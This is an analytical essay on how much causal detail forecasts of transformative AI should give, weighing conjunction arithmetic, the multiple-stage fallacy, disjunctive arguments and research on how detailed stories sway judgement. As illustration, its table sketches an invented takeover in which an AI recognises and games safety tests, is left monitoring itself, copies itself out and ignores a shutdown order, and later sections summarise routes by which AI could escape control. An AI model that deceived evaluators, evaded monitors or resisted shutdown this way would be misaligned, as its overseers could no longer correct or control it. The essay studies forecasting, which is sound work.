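# How much mechanistic detail should scenario forecasts of transformative AI be required to give?

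## What is being asked for when someone asks for the mechanism?

A scenario forecast of transformative AI describes how very powerful artificial intelligence might change the world, through a series of events leading from the present to some outcome. Some forecasters expect a catastrophe, even human extinction, while others expect great benefits, such as an end to disease. Both groups are repeatedly asked exactly how the outcome they expect would come about.

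The request for a mechanism has reached mainstream news coverage of AI's dangers. In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic publicly warned that AI might kill off humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) treats how, "exactly", AI would do this as the obvious next question and gives two broad answers: people turn extremely powerful AI into a weapon, or people lose control of it. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) ask "But how?" and answer with stories about omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, sorted by who meant to kill: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody.

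People also ask for the mechanism behind hopeful claims. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that AI may help to cure all disease, "maybe within the next decade or so". In *Will AI solve medicine?*, an episode of their podcast on medical innovation, Dattani and Trefethen discussed his remark and asked what curing everything would require beyond algorithms. The Center for Humane Technology's interview with the physician Emilia Javorsky, *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, starts from a similar doubt about whether even an AI far more capable than people could cure cancer in the way its promoters describe.

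In each case someone names a cause (advanced AI) and an end state (extinction, or health for all), and the listener wants to know how the cause would lead to the end state.

### Scenario, forecast and mechanism

Galison's *The Future of Scenarios* traces the modern use of "scenario" to Herman Kahn, an American strategist who wrote about nuclear war. Nobody had lived through a thermonuclear war, so planners had no history to study, and Kahn proposed that they write hypothetical histories instead. In 1962 he described a scenario as an attempt to set out a hypothetical sequence of events "in more or less detail", but he didn't specify how much detail that meant. Five years later Kahn and Anthony Wiener wrote that scenarios should focus attention on "causal processes and decision points", in a sentence that the European Environment Agency (EEA) quotes.

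Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, collected 77 definitions of the term and counted the words in them. "Future" was the most common by a wide margin, followed by "description", "possible", "plausible" and "story". Many scenario planners also insist that scenarios come in sets, each differing from the others in some way that matters. People use the word more loosely in arguments about AI, and that looser sense is more useful here. In this sense, a scenario is a described course of events leading from the present to some outcome, with or without a probability attached.

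A forecast includes a claim about likelihood. Erich Jantsch, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity*, called forecasting a "probabilistic statement" about the future, made with fairly high confidence. Many scenario planners decline to make such statements and claim only that a scenario is plausible, meaning consistent with what people know. They usually put no number on plausibility. Kees van der Heijden, one of the planners in Spaniol and Rowland's collection, held that scenarios come from "causal rather than probabilistic thinking". A scenario forecast needs both kinds of thinking because its author tells a causal story and claims that it is likely.

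The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In 2016, Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defined it by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, counting AI as transformative if its effect on the world would be at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, later complained that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something smaller. The definition covers only the size of the effect, not how it would come about, so it includes both an AI that ended disease and one that ended humanity.

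That missing part is the mechanism, the chain of causes by which one state of affairs would bring about another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that most philosophers of science accept: a mechanism consists of parts that produce something through their actions and interactions. A sequence in time is not enough, since Tuesday comes before Wednesday but does not cause it. A story in which robots become common in 2027 and win legal rights a few years later is only a sequence until the author explains why anyone would grant the rights.

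Naming a cause isn't enough to give the mechanism either. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is true and worth knowing, but it leaves out what smoke does in the lung to cause the cancer.

A forecaster cannot check a proposed mechanism the way a biologist can check an account of how cells make proteins, because the events it describes have not happened yet. The most a forecaster can offer is a chain of causes that would produce the outcome if certain conditions held.

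### Causal and circumstantial detail

People who ask a forecaster for more detail may get either causal or circumstantial detail. Causal detail explains why one step leads to the next and how the actors get past the obstacles. Circumstantial detail consists of names, dates and incidents that the author could change without affecting whether the outcome follows.

One of Critch and Tsimerman's stories has plenty of both causal and circumstantial detail. Robots come to do nearly all the work, and most people starve, though nobody intends to wipe out humanity. Covering farmland with solar panels pays better than farming it, and humans, who by then have little money and few votes, cannot stop the change. This detail is causal because without it a reader would not know why the food ran out. The story also puts the share of humanoids in big cities that are robots at "say, 2%". That figure is circumstantial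 because people would starve just the same if it were 1% or 5%.

So a rough test is to change the detail and see whether the outcome still follows. Philosophers of mechanism apply a similar test to explanations, which they think should include only the factors that bear on how the thing works. Two of them, Carl Craver and David Kaplan, say that "some details are necessary" for a model to explain a thing's inner workings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this does not mean every added detail makes an explanation better.

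One group of scenario writers, quoted by Galison, explained that they included circumstantial details because these give "a sense of credibility to the setting". At the end of the 1980s, the US Department of Energy needed to know how people might dig into a nuclear waste store in New Mexico at any time in the next 10,000 years. In one of the group's scenarios, set in 2091, a "Feminist Alternative Potash Corporation" finds the warning markers, understands them, does not believe them, and mines straight into the waste. The disbelief causes the disaster, and the company's name and the year have nothing to do with it.

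### One claim at five levels of detail

A forecaster might claim that AI will seize control from humanity, or that it will end disease. Either claim can be as short as a few words or as long as a novel. Each row below adds detail to the row above it, and the names and figures in the last row are invented.

| Level of detail | Takeover | End of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Bare outcome | AI will take control of the world from humanity. | AI will end disease. |
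| Outcome with a general reason | AI will take control because it will be more capable than people and will have aims they did not intend. | AI will end disease because it will understand biology far better than any researcher does. |
| Named causal steps | A company trains an AI system that has aims nobody intended. The system hides them, copies itself to outside computers, gains control of infrastructure and resists attempts to shut it down. | AI systems find out what causes each disease and design treatments. Trials show which treatments work, factories make them, and clinics give them to everyone who needs them. |
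| Steps with actors, abilities and obstacles | The company tests for bad aims, but the system can recognise a test and behaves well in it. Monitors would notice the copying, but the company has handed the monitoring to the same system. The copies earn money online to rent computers. Governments could cut the power, but by the time they agree to do it the system runs the grid. | Existing patient data are too poor to learn from, so governments pay hospitals to collect better data. The system can then predict how a drug will act in a whole body, and few drugs fail in trials. Firms see no profit in rare diseases, so governments promise in advance to buy the cures. Health workers carry treatments to places that have no clinic. |
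| Dated narrative with quantities | In March 2031 Northlight, a company in Seattle, trains a system called Juno, which passes all 212 safety tests. By June, 40,000 copies of Juno are running in eleven countries. In January 2032 Juno, which now runs 70% of the world's power grids, ignores a shutdown order from the US president. | In 2029 thirty governments put $60 billion into a shared patient database. By 2033 a system called Linden has designed 900 drugs, and 840 pass their trials. By 2038 factories in Pune and Leipzig make two billion doses a year. In May 2044 a clinic in Lima treats the last patient. |

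Public figures sometimes predict an outcome without saying how it would come about. The Argument, an online magazine, lists such promises about AI and cancer, including one from the US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, that AI is going to cure it. A general reason gives the listener something to dispute, but like "smoking causes lung cancer", it still doesn't explain how the cause produces the effect.

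The mechanism begins with the named causal steps, most of which are essential to the outcome in the account given. For example, the takeover described doesn't happen if the system never gets out of the company's computers, and nobody gets well if the treatments never leave the factory. Once the steps are named, a doubter can question each one.

Doubters usually ask about abilities and obstacles, which first appear in the fourth row. Axios lists what AI would have to get much better at before it could escape human control: planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. A takeover account at this level has to include those abilities or explain how the AI manages without them. For medicine, Javorsky's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, published by the Future of Life Institute, lists the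 complexity of biology, poor data and misaligned incentives as obstacles. Dattani and Trefethen follow a drug from discovery through testing and manufacturing to delivery, and a claim that AI will end disease has to address each of those stages. An author can name an obstacle and still explain poorly how it would be overcome, for example by assuming that governments would dither until the AI ran the power grid, which is far from obvious. But readers can then see the weak point and challenge it.

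The dated narrative adds the least to the mechanism, although it looks like the largest advance. If Northlight were in Shenzhen, Juno had 30,000 copies, or the last patient were in Hanoi, the outcome would follow as well, or as badly, as it did before. A date or a number becomes causal detail whenever the outcome depends on it. For example, if engineers were going to have a monitor by 2033 that Juno could not fool, it matters a good deal that Juno arrives in 2031. But the outcome does not depend on most of the details in the row.

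### What the scenario is for

People write scenarios for different purposes, and the purpose affects which details a listener has any reason to ask for.

Some scenarios are meant as forecasts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), for example, gives its goal as "predictive accuracy". A forecast calls for dates and quantities that later events can confirm or refute, but each one added generally makes the whole forecast less likely to be right, because two claims are never more probable together than either is alone (the conjunction rule).

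Other authors only want to show that something could happen. Critch and Tsimerman offer their stories as possibilities and say that none of them is inevitable. Such an account needs causal detail at the step a doubter thinks is impossible, but it doesn't need dates, because one workable route is enough to show that the outcome is possible.

Planners use scenarios to test plans. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that British officials can test their policies against. It does not estimate how likely these futures are, and it leaves out any response by the UK government because that is what officials want to test. Testing a plan requires more detail about the conditions it would face, such as how many jobs have gone and who controls the best systems, than about what caused them, because the plan has to cope with those conditions whatever the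 cause.

Some scenarios are meant to persuade. In July 2026, AI Futures Project followed AI 2027 with *AI 2040*, a second long scenario, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", and the group gives something like it only a 5–20% chance, according to the summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it "a wish list". To persuade, a scenario needs detail that lets readers picture the outcome and believe that someone could reach it, so even circumstantial detail is useful here. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related point in August 2026, in remarks that Willison (2026) reposted. He said that merely stating that AI will cure cancer is by now more of a cliché than an inspiration, and that most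 people think it deceptive.

One scenario can serve more than one of these purposes. Critch and Tsimerman want to show that omnicide is possible, and also hope their stories will win public support for preventing it. This easily leads to misunderstandings, such as when a critic demands dates from an author who claimed only that an outcome was possible, or when a reader mistakes a vivid recommendation for a forecast.

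The question is how far down the table a forecaster must go before others should take the claim seriously, and which details they can fairly insist on. We need to ask this about each column, because someone who promises the end of disease may not owe the same account as someone who predicts the end of humanity.

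## Does adding detail make a scenario less probable?

The story of Northlight and Juno makes dozens of claims and is wrong if any of them is wrong, so it is much less likely to come true than the single claim that AI will take control of the world from humanity. The added detail doesn't make the takeover itself less likely, though critics of long scenarios sometimes conclude that it does.

### The story and the outcome

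For any two claims A and B, the conjunction rule is

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

where P stands for probability. It holds because every case in which A and B are both true is also a case in which A is true. A takeover that starts in Seattle is still a takeover, but a takeover could start somewhere else.

The chain rule gives the size of the drop. For three claims it is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

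and longer chains work the same way. P(B given A) is a conditional probability, meaning how likely B is on the assumption that A happens. Suppose a story has five steps, each with a probability of 0.6 if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is 0.6 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.08. Every step is more likely than not, and yet the story has only about one chance in thirteen.

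Each step's probability has to be estimated given the earlier steps, because the five separate probabilities don't determine the probability of the whole story. Suppose each step, considered by itself, has a probability of 0.6. If the steps are independent, the story still has a probability of about 0.08. If they all depend on whether governments take the danger seriously, so that either all five happen or none does, its probability is 0.6. If some steps make others less likely, it could even be zero.

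Suppose someone writes twenty stories about how AI takes over, each with a probability of 1%, and no two of them could both come true. Their probabilities then add up, so the probability of a takeover is at least 20%, and higher if there are routes nobody has written down. Showing that each story is very unlikely therefore gives a critic no reason to think a takeover is unlikely.

Circumstantial detail therefore makes a story less probable but doesn't change the probability of its outcome. Stating an essential step lowers neither probability. If AI can't take over without escaping its developer's computers, anyone who predicts a takeover has already predicted the escape. Reading about the escape may lead someone to lower their estimate of a takeover, but they are correcting an earlier estimate that overlooked how hard escaping would be. So it is unfair to demand a mechanism from a forecaster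 and then mark the forecast down for having many steps, without showing that any of them is doubtful.

### Burdensome details

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist known for warning that AI will kill everyone, wrote the best-known attack on detailed forecasts, *Burdensome Details* (2007). It starts from experiments in which people judged a combination of events more probable than one of its parts (the conjunction fallacy). Yudkowsky reasoned that if people make this mistake, futurists can win them over with "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories".

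Yudkowsky thought that people average the plausibility of a scenario's parts, so that a likely detail seems to make up for an unlikely one, when they should add up the implausibility instead. He measures a claim's "absurdity" in bits, where each bit halves the probability. A claim with even odds has one bit, and a claim with one chance in 16 has four. If the two claims are independent, together they have five bits, or one chance in 32, and adding more detail can't lower the total.

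He advised taking each detail separately and asking how anyone knows it. If a futurist describes a nanotechnology war that begins when China refuses to abide by an arms-control agreement, readers should ask how the futurist knows it will be China. He also warned against counting evidence for one part of a package as evidence for the rest. This is good advice for readers of AI scenarios. Evidence that AI models are improving quickly supports the early steps of the Juno story, but not the step in which governments delay until Juno runs the power grid.

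A year earlier, Yudkowsky (2006) had applied the argument to Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. In a mailing list message, *Re: Anti-singularity spam*, he complained that the book had "far, far too many details to be true". He then took much of this back, saying that to justify the criticism he would have to pick a specific detail and show that it was wrong, because otherwise "you might as well say the same about a detailed physics textbook".

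The number of details in a scenario is not by itself an objection to it. A physics textbook contains thousands of claims and is still mostly right, because each claim is close to certain given the others.

Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to reassurances. Someone may say that a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E, when all five must hold to prevent disaster. The reasoning also applies to promises of benefit, since patients stay ill if any stage between the data and the clinic fails.

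Richard Loosemore replied on the same list the same day with *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (2006), which first questioned the experiments. In one of them, people gave a higher probability to a California earthquake causing a deadly flood than other people gave to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. Loosemore suggested, as a possible explanation, that the second group may never have thought of earthquakes. The conjunction rule compares two claims given the same knowledge, but a detail can add knowledge. Someone who hears about a route they had overlooked can therefore reasonably raise their estimate of the outcome without breaking the rule.

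He also denied that futurists always mean their claims as a conjunction. They may be listing factors that push the same way, or giving "semi-independent lines of argument". If a futurist has five reasons to expect very capable AI, and any one of them would be enough, then losing one weakens the case only a little, and multiplying the five probabilities is the wrong calculation.

Loosemore is right that a reader has to work out whether the parts of a forecast are steps or reasons before doing any arithmetic. But he is too lenient with futurists when he says the dependence between their arguments may be almost impossible to specify. Someone who calls an outcome likely should be able to say which parts of the story it depends on. Yudkowsky's example contrasted "someone will create AI" with "someone will create AI by reverse-engineering the human brain". The leading models of 2026 did not come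 from reverse-engineering the brain, so anyone who had insisted on that detail would have been wrong about the method but right about the direction of the field.

### Marcus on AI 2027

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same kind of objection to AI 2027 in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He called the scenario "a house of improbable longshots" and compared its appeal to the Linda problem, in which people judge a former student activist more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. He supposed that the scenario needs eight things to happen, each with a 5% chance. The chance of all eight happening is then 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion.

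He assumed "for simplicity" that the eight things were independent, which is the main reason his answer is so small. If we keep his 5% for the first, AI that is great at AI research, but suppose that each of the other seven would then have an even chance, the answer becomes 0.04%, which is still small but ten million times larger than his. The steps clearly aren't independent in the scenario, where AI that does research speeds up the invention of better AI. There is now some evidence for that link. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

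Marcus also conflates two ways for a step to fail. He says that if one longshot is late, the whole timeline moves back, and also that if any single step doesn't happen, the entire scenario fails. A late step would make a forecast for 2027 wrong, but the danger may still be there in 2035. His multiplication applies to the story as written, with its specific dates and an ending in which bioengineered pets replace people. It is little evidence about the chance that AI takes over at some point in some way. Marcus wouldn't promise that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, was more than ten years away.

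Marcus's other complaints are stronger. The scenario includes no probabilities for alternative courses of events, so a reader cannot work out from it how probable the outcome is. He also found no real mechanism behind the series of ever more capable AI systems, which in his view "just happens, by magic". His complaints that the scenario has too much detail and too little are compatible, because he thought it had plenty of dates and drama but few reasons why each step would lead to the next. Giving a step a probability above 5% would require such reasons.

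### Two estimates in steps

Other forecasters have assigned probabilities to the steps without writing a story around them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems would seek power, escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe, by which he meant the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He assigned a probability to each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true.

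| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands the value of power. | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it. | 80% | 52% |
| Building such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building AI that will, but that still looks attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
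| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He never put much weight on the exact figure. His low and high guesses for the premises gave estimates from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also described estimates from these premises as lower bounds, because AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the six were false.

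The table contains almost no incidental detail. It names no company or country, and its only date is the deadline. Removing such details could raise the probability of the AI 2027 scenario, but anyone who wanted to raise the 5% would have to argue about a premise or find another route. Nate Soares, a researcher who is very pessimistic about AI, agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the risk was at least 5%, but thought the number "much too low".

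*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) divides its forecast into ten steps. It defines "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less, with enough chips and robots to do it at scale. This is a stricter standard than the one for transformative AI.

| Step by 2043 | Probability given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
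| Researchers invent the algorithms. | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do. | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour. | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies make cheap, good robots in large numbers. | 60% | 2.3% |
| They massively expand the production of chips and power. | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it. | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay. | 90% | 0.7% |
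| Wars don't derail it. | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it. | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it. | 95% | 0.4% |

They anticipated the criticism and conceded that any framework of this kind is "almost fated to produce low odds", but said they had kept the steps generic enough to cover many routes. They had also estimated each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened. For example, they thought war and regulation more likely in a world with AGI than in one without it.

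Three and a half years later, several of the steps look very different. In 2023 they thought something fundamental was missing from the algorithms. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3%. That is still far from nearly all work, and the index doesn't cover physical jobs. Models are also still less reliable than their best results suggest. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models answered 96–98% of easy questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently.

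Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried that AI might need the same 20 to 30 years of sequential experience as a human expert, so that AI chemists and lawyers would arrive only around 2073. AI did not need that much time in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, using a model that nobody had spent thirty years training, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*. The worry is more persuasive for skills that can be learned only by acting in the physical world, such as their example of a chef who bakes one soufflé after another.

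The lowest number in the table, 16%, is for cost. They estimated that a human-level AGI running on 2023 hardware might cost about $1 million an hour. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. At $1 million an hour, those roughly 20,000 hours of work would have cost about $20 billion, more than Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter. Claude doesn't meet their definition of AGI, so this doesn't refute the estimate, but it makes it hard to believe that highly skilled work requires nearly that much computing.

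They also doubted that companies would invest enough in chips and power if the returns were uncertain. By late October 2026, five large technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, mostly on data centres and what goes into them, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. Their doubts about robots are better supported. Even driverless cars, which the two forecasters used as an example of slow progress, were running in only about ten cities when Marcus wrote about AI 2027. The derailments, such as a war or a ban, could still happen, since most of the period to 2043 lies ahead.

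Treating the first two steps as certain, which is generous, raises the estimate from 0.4% to only 1.7%. Treating the cost step as certain too raises it to 10%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the probability of the cost step, and a critic should start there instead of objecting that the estimate has ten steps.

Even if the 0.4% estimate is correct, the risk of catastrophe could be higher. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set aside scenarios in which a superintelligent system kills everyone with a single act, because those scenarios don't depend on the hourly cost of AI labour.

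### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky had warned people about long conjunctions, but he came to think that some applied the warning too strongly. In 2016 he described the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone breaks an event into stages, gives each a probability, multiplies them, and concludes that the event is very unlikely. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. After Trump had passed four stages, his chance of passing the last two was 25% by the same method, but 74% according to prediction markets.

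Yudkowsky thought that people who reason this way tend to make three mistakes. First, they treat the stages as independent, or fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the early ones had happened. For example, a Trump who has won four stages is a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August. Second, they leave out other routes to the outcome. Third, they are reluctant to call any stage nearly certain, so adding stages can make the overall probability arbitrarily low.

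Both AI estimates use conditional probabilities, so the crudest version of the first charge doesn't apply to them. The subtler version, that forecasters accept the need to condition on earlier steps but don't adjust their numbers enough, may still apply to the 16% for cost. Researchers can only develop and test algorithms on computers they can afford. If they find algorithms for AGI well before 2043, that is evidence that AGI needs less computing than a forecaster would have guessed beforehand, so the cost step should become a good deal more likely.

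Carlsmith listed much the same dangers in his report. To test whether the number of premises was lowering his estimate, he rewrote the argument with three premises instead of six and again got about 5%. He didn't think this proved much, since he was already used to his first set of numbers. He also noted that fewer premises can hide how much has to happen for the conclusion to be true.

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman (2016) defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replying that his probabilities were conditional, that he had looked for other routes and found them negligible, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He added that businesses use the same method to predict how many people will get through each stage of a process such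 as a sale, and that it does much better there than guessing the total. However, businesses can check their guesses against thousands of customers, and nobody can check a takeover forecast that way.

Kaufman has the stronger argument, because multiplying conditional probabilities is the chain rule and cannot be a fallacy. The mistakes Yudkowsky lists are real, but a critic has to show that a particular estimate contains one, by naming the missing route or the probability that is too low.

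The mistakes Yudkowsky lists are real, but a critic has to show that a particular estimate makes them, by naming the route it omits or the probability it sets too low.

### Many routes to the same outcome

A disjunctive argument holds that an outcome is likely because many routes lead to it, even if each route is unlikely. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, used this kind of argument to answer the complaint about burdensome details. He accepted criticism of the usual story, in which one AI becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over the world. He then looked for steps in the story that an AI could do without.

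Sotala pointed out that an AI might not need to escape, because a company might release it voluntarily under competitive pressure, or someone might release it out of ethical conviction or desperation. Even a confined AI might be in control if it gave a company such good advice that nobody dared to ignore it. Superintelligence isn't essential either, since an AI that was good enough at biological warfare, hacking or manipulation could do enormous damage without being better than people at everything else. In one of Sotala's scenarios, several fairly weak AIs attack humanity early, despite poor odds, because each fears that a rival will move first.

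This is a reply to anyone who thinks that blocking one route is enough. It doesn't show that the total probability is high, because Sotala's summary includes no probabilities for the routes.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. People kept telling him that catastrophe seemed to require a long string of unlikely events, and he answered that survival does instead. He argued that leading developers need enough time, researchers need to spot every lethal problem early enough to solve it, managers need to tell real solutions from fake ones, and nobody can leak the technology. He allowed that some of these trade off against each other, so a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team, but he still thought that many separate things had to go right at once.

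Soares roughly reverses Carlsmith's argument. The catastrophe Carlsmith describes requires all six of his premises to be true, while Soares argues that survival requires many things to go right together, though not necessarily everything on his list. Their underlying disagreement is about what happens by default, which neither can settle by counting steps.

Soares recognised that the multiple-stage objection could apply to his own argument. Suppose survival requires ten things, each with an 80% chance. If they are independent, the chance of survival is 11%, but if they either all happen or all fail, it is 80%. He agreed that his requirements were correlated, and that if humanity were more competent than he expected, it might meet many of them at once. He thought such competence unlikely, citing the US government's response to COVID-19. His confidence therefore depends mostly on his judgement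 of human competence, and much less on the number of requirements.

People can pad a list of routes just as they can pad a list of steps. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that slightly overestimating each of many routes makes their sum far too high. In the earlier example, twenty stories at 1% each came to 20%. If the right figure for each were 0.2%, the total would be 4%, and hardly anyone can tell a 1% story from a 0.2% story by feel. The essay adds that people seldom do the sum openly and instead just say that the case is disjunctive, which leaves the overestimate implicit.

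Routes can also share a step. Most of Sotala's routes differ in how an AI gets free or becomes powerful, but they all need an AI that acts against human interests and can do great harm. If developers could reliably prevent either condition, most of the routes would fail. When all routes share a step, the probability of the outcome is the probability of that step multiplied by the probability that at least one route works given that step. Adding routes that need the same step cannot raise the probability of the outcome above the probability of that step.

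A commenter, titotal, found a shared step of this kind in Soares's argument. Soares had listed what people must do to avoid building a dangerous AI, but not the premise that such an AI, once built, would defeat humanity. Titotal thought that was quite unlikely. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, defended the premise, mainly by arguing that human brains are very poor at science compared with what a machine could achieve.

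## Do detailed stories distort judgement, or improve it?

Someone who correctly multiplies the probabilities of a story's steps will never judge the story more likely than its ending. Most readers don't do this, and psychologists have spent about fifty years studying how they judge stories instead. A well-chosen detail often makes an outcome seem more likely to people, though psychologists disagree about how often this is a mistake. They have studied the people who write the stories less, but some evidence suggests that learning to work out scenarios makes forecasters slightly more accurate.

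### A cause makes its effect seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described an experiment they ran in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that, in 1983, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations.

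The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers.) The estimate for both events should have been no higher than the estimate for the suspension alone, but it was more than three times as high.

The same pattern appeared in other questions. Forecasters thought a 30% drop in American oil consumption was less likely (0.22%) than the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36%). In the flood question that Loosemore discussed, students put the probability of a flood from any cause at 2.2% and the probability of one caused by a California earthquake at 3.1%.

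In each case the added event would explain the outcome. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people find it more natural to ask how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. A break in relations would have been quite likely after an invasion of Poland, and that higher probability raised the estimate for the whole story. The same could easily happen with an AI scenario. A reader who learns that Juno runs 70% of the world's power grids may find it easy to believe that Juno could ignore a shutdown order, and may forget to ask how likely Juno was to end up running the grids.

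Loosemore suggests that a detail may simply remind people of a way the event could happen that they had overlooked. This is hard to rule out for the flood but less convincing for Poland, which had been under martial law since December 1981. Professional forecasters would hardly have needed reminding of that seven months later, although some may not have connected it with a break in relations.

One experiment separated the effect of a causal link from the effect of extra detail. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether he was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second option cannot be more probable than the first, but 58% chose it. For another group, the second option was that Mr F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated man, Mr G., was over 55. The error rate fell to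 29%. The extra claim was as long and as probable as before, but it no longer helped to explain the heart attack.

Asking forecasters for mechanisms gives doubters the causal detail they need to test a claim, but that detail also tends to make the claim seem likelier than it is.

### Stories that fit and stories that run smoothly

A detail that causes nothing else in the story can also persuade, if it fits what people already believe about someone. In the Linda problem, which Marcus used against AI 2027, Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

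Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to representativeness, the tendency to judge how probable something is by how well it matches one's picture of a person or situation. Linda doesn't sound like a bank teller, but she sounds a little like a feminist bank teller. When they left out her personality and described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the answer right.

Knowing the subject didn't prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital doctors short cases, such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, and asked them to rank each patient's possible symptoms by probability. Shortness of breath is typical in a patient with a clot, while partial paralysis is very unusual. On average, 91% of the doctors' answers ranked the combination of an unusual symptom and a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone. Training in statistics helped only when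 the question made the comparison obvious. Doctoral students who had taken several advanced courses in probability did about as badly as everyone else when the two descriptions of Linda were in a list of eight. In a simpler version that asked for ratings, the error rate among graduate students with some training in statistics was 36%.

An AI scenario can fit a stereotype in the same way. Readers who already think technology companies are reckless will find it natural that Northlight hands its monitoring to the system it is supposed to monitor. That may well be a good guess about companies, but how well the detail fits the stereotype doesn't measure how often companies do such things.

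Kahneman and Tversky had described a related habit, the simulation heuristic, in 1982. People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine a course of events that leads to it, whereas representativeness concerns how well the pieces match. Someone who hears only that AI will take control has to work out alone how that could happen, and if nothing comes to mind the claim will seem far-fetched. A scenario writer supplies the steps with the difficulties already removed. Neither experience gives the reader much information about the probability, because how easy a story is to imagine depends a good deal on the writer's skill.

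Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability, but they warned against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. They expected people to judge an outcome that follows a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, as more likely than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. The end-of-disease story describes such a plan. Each stage sounds achievable, and most of the ways the plan could fail are too dull or too unlikely to include.

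### Did people misunderstand the question?

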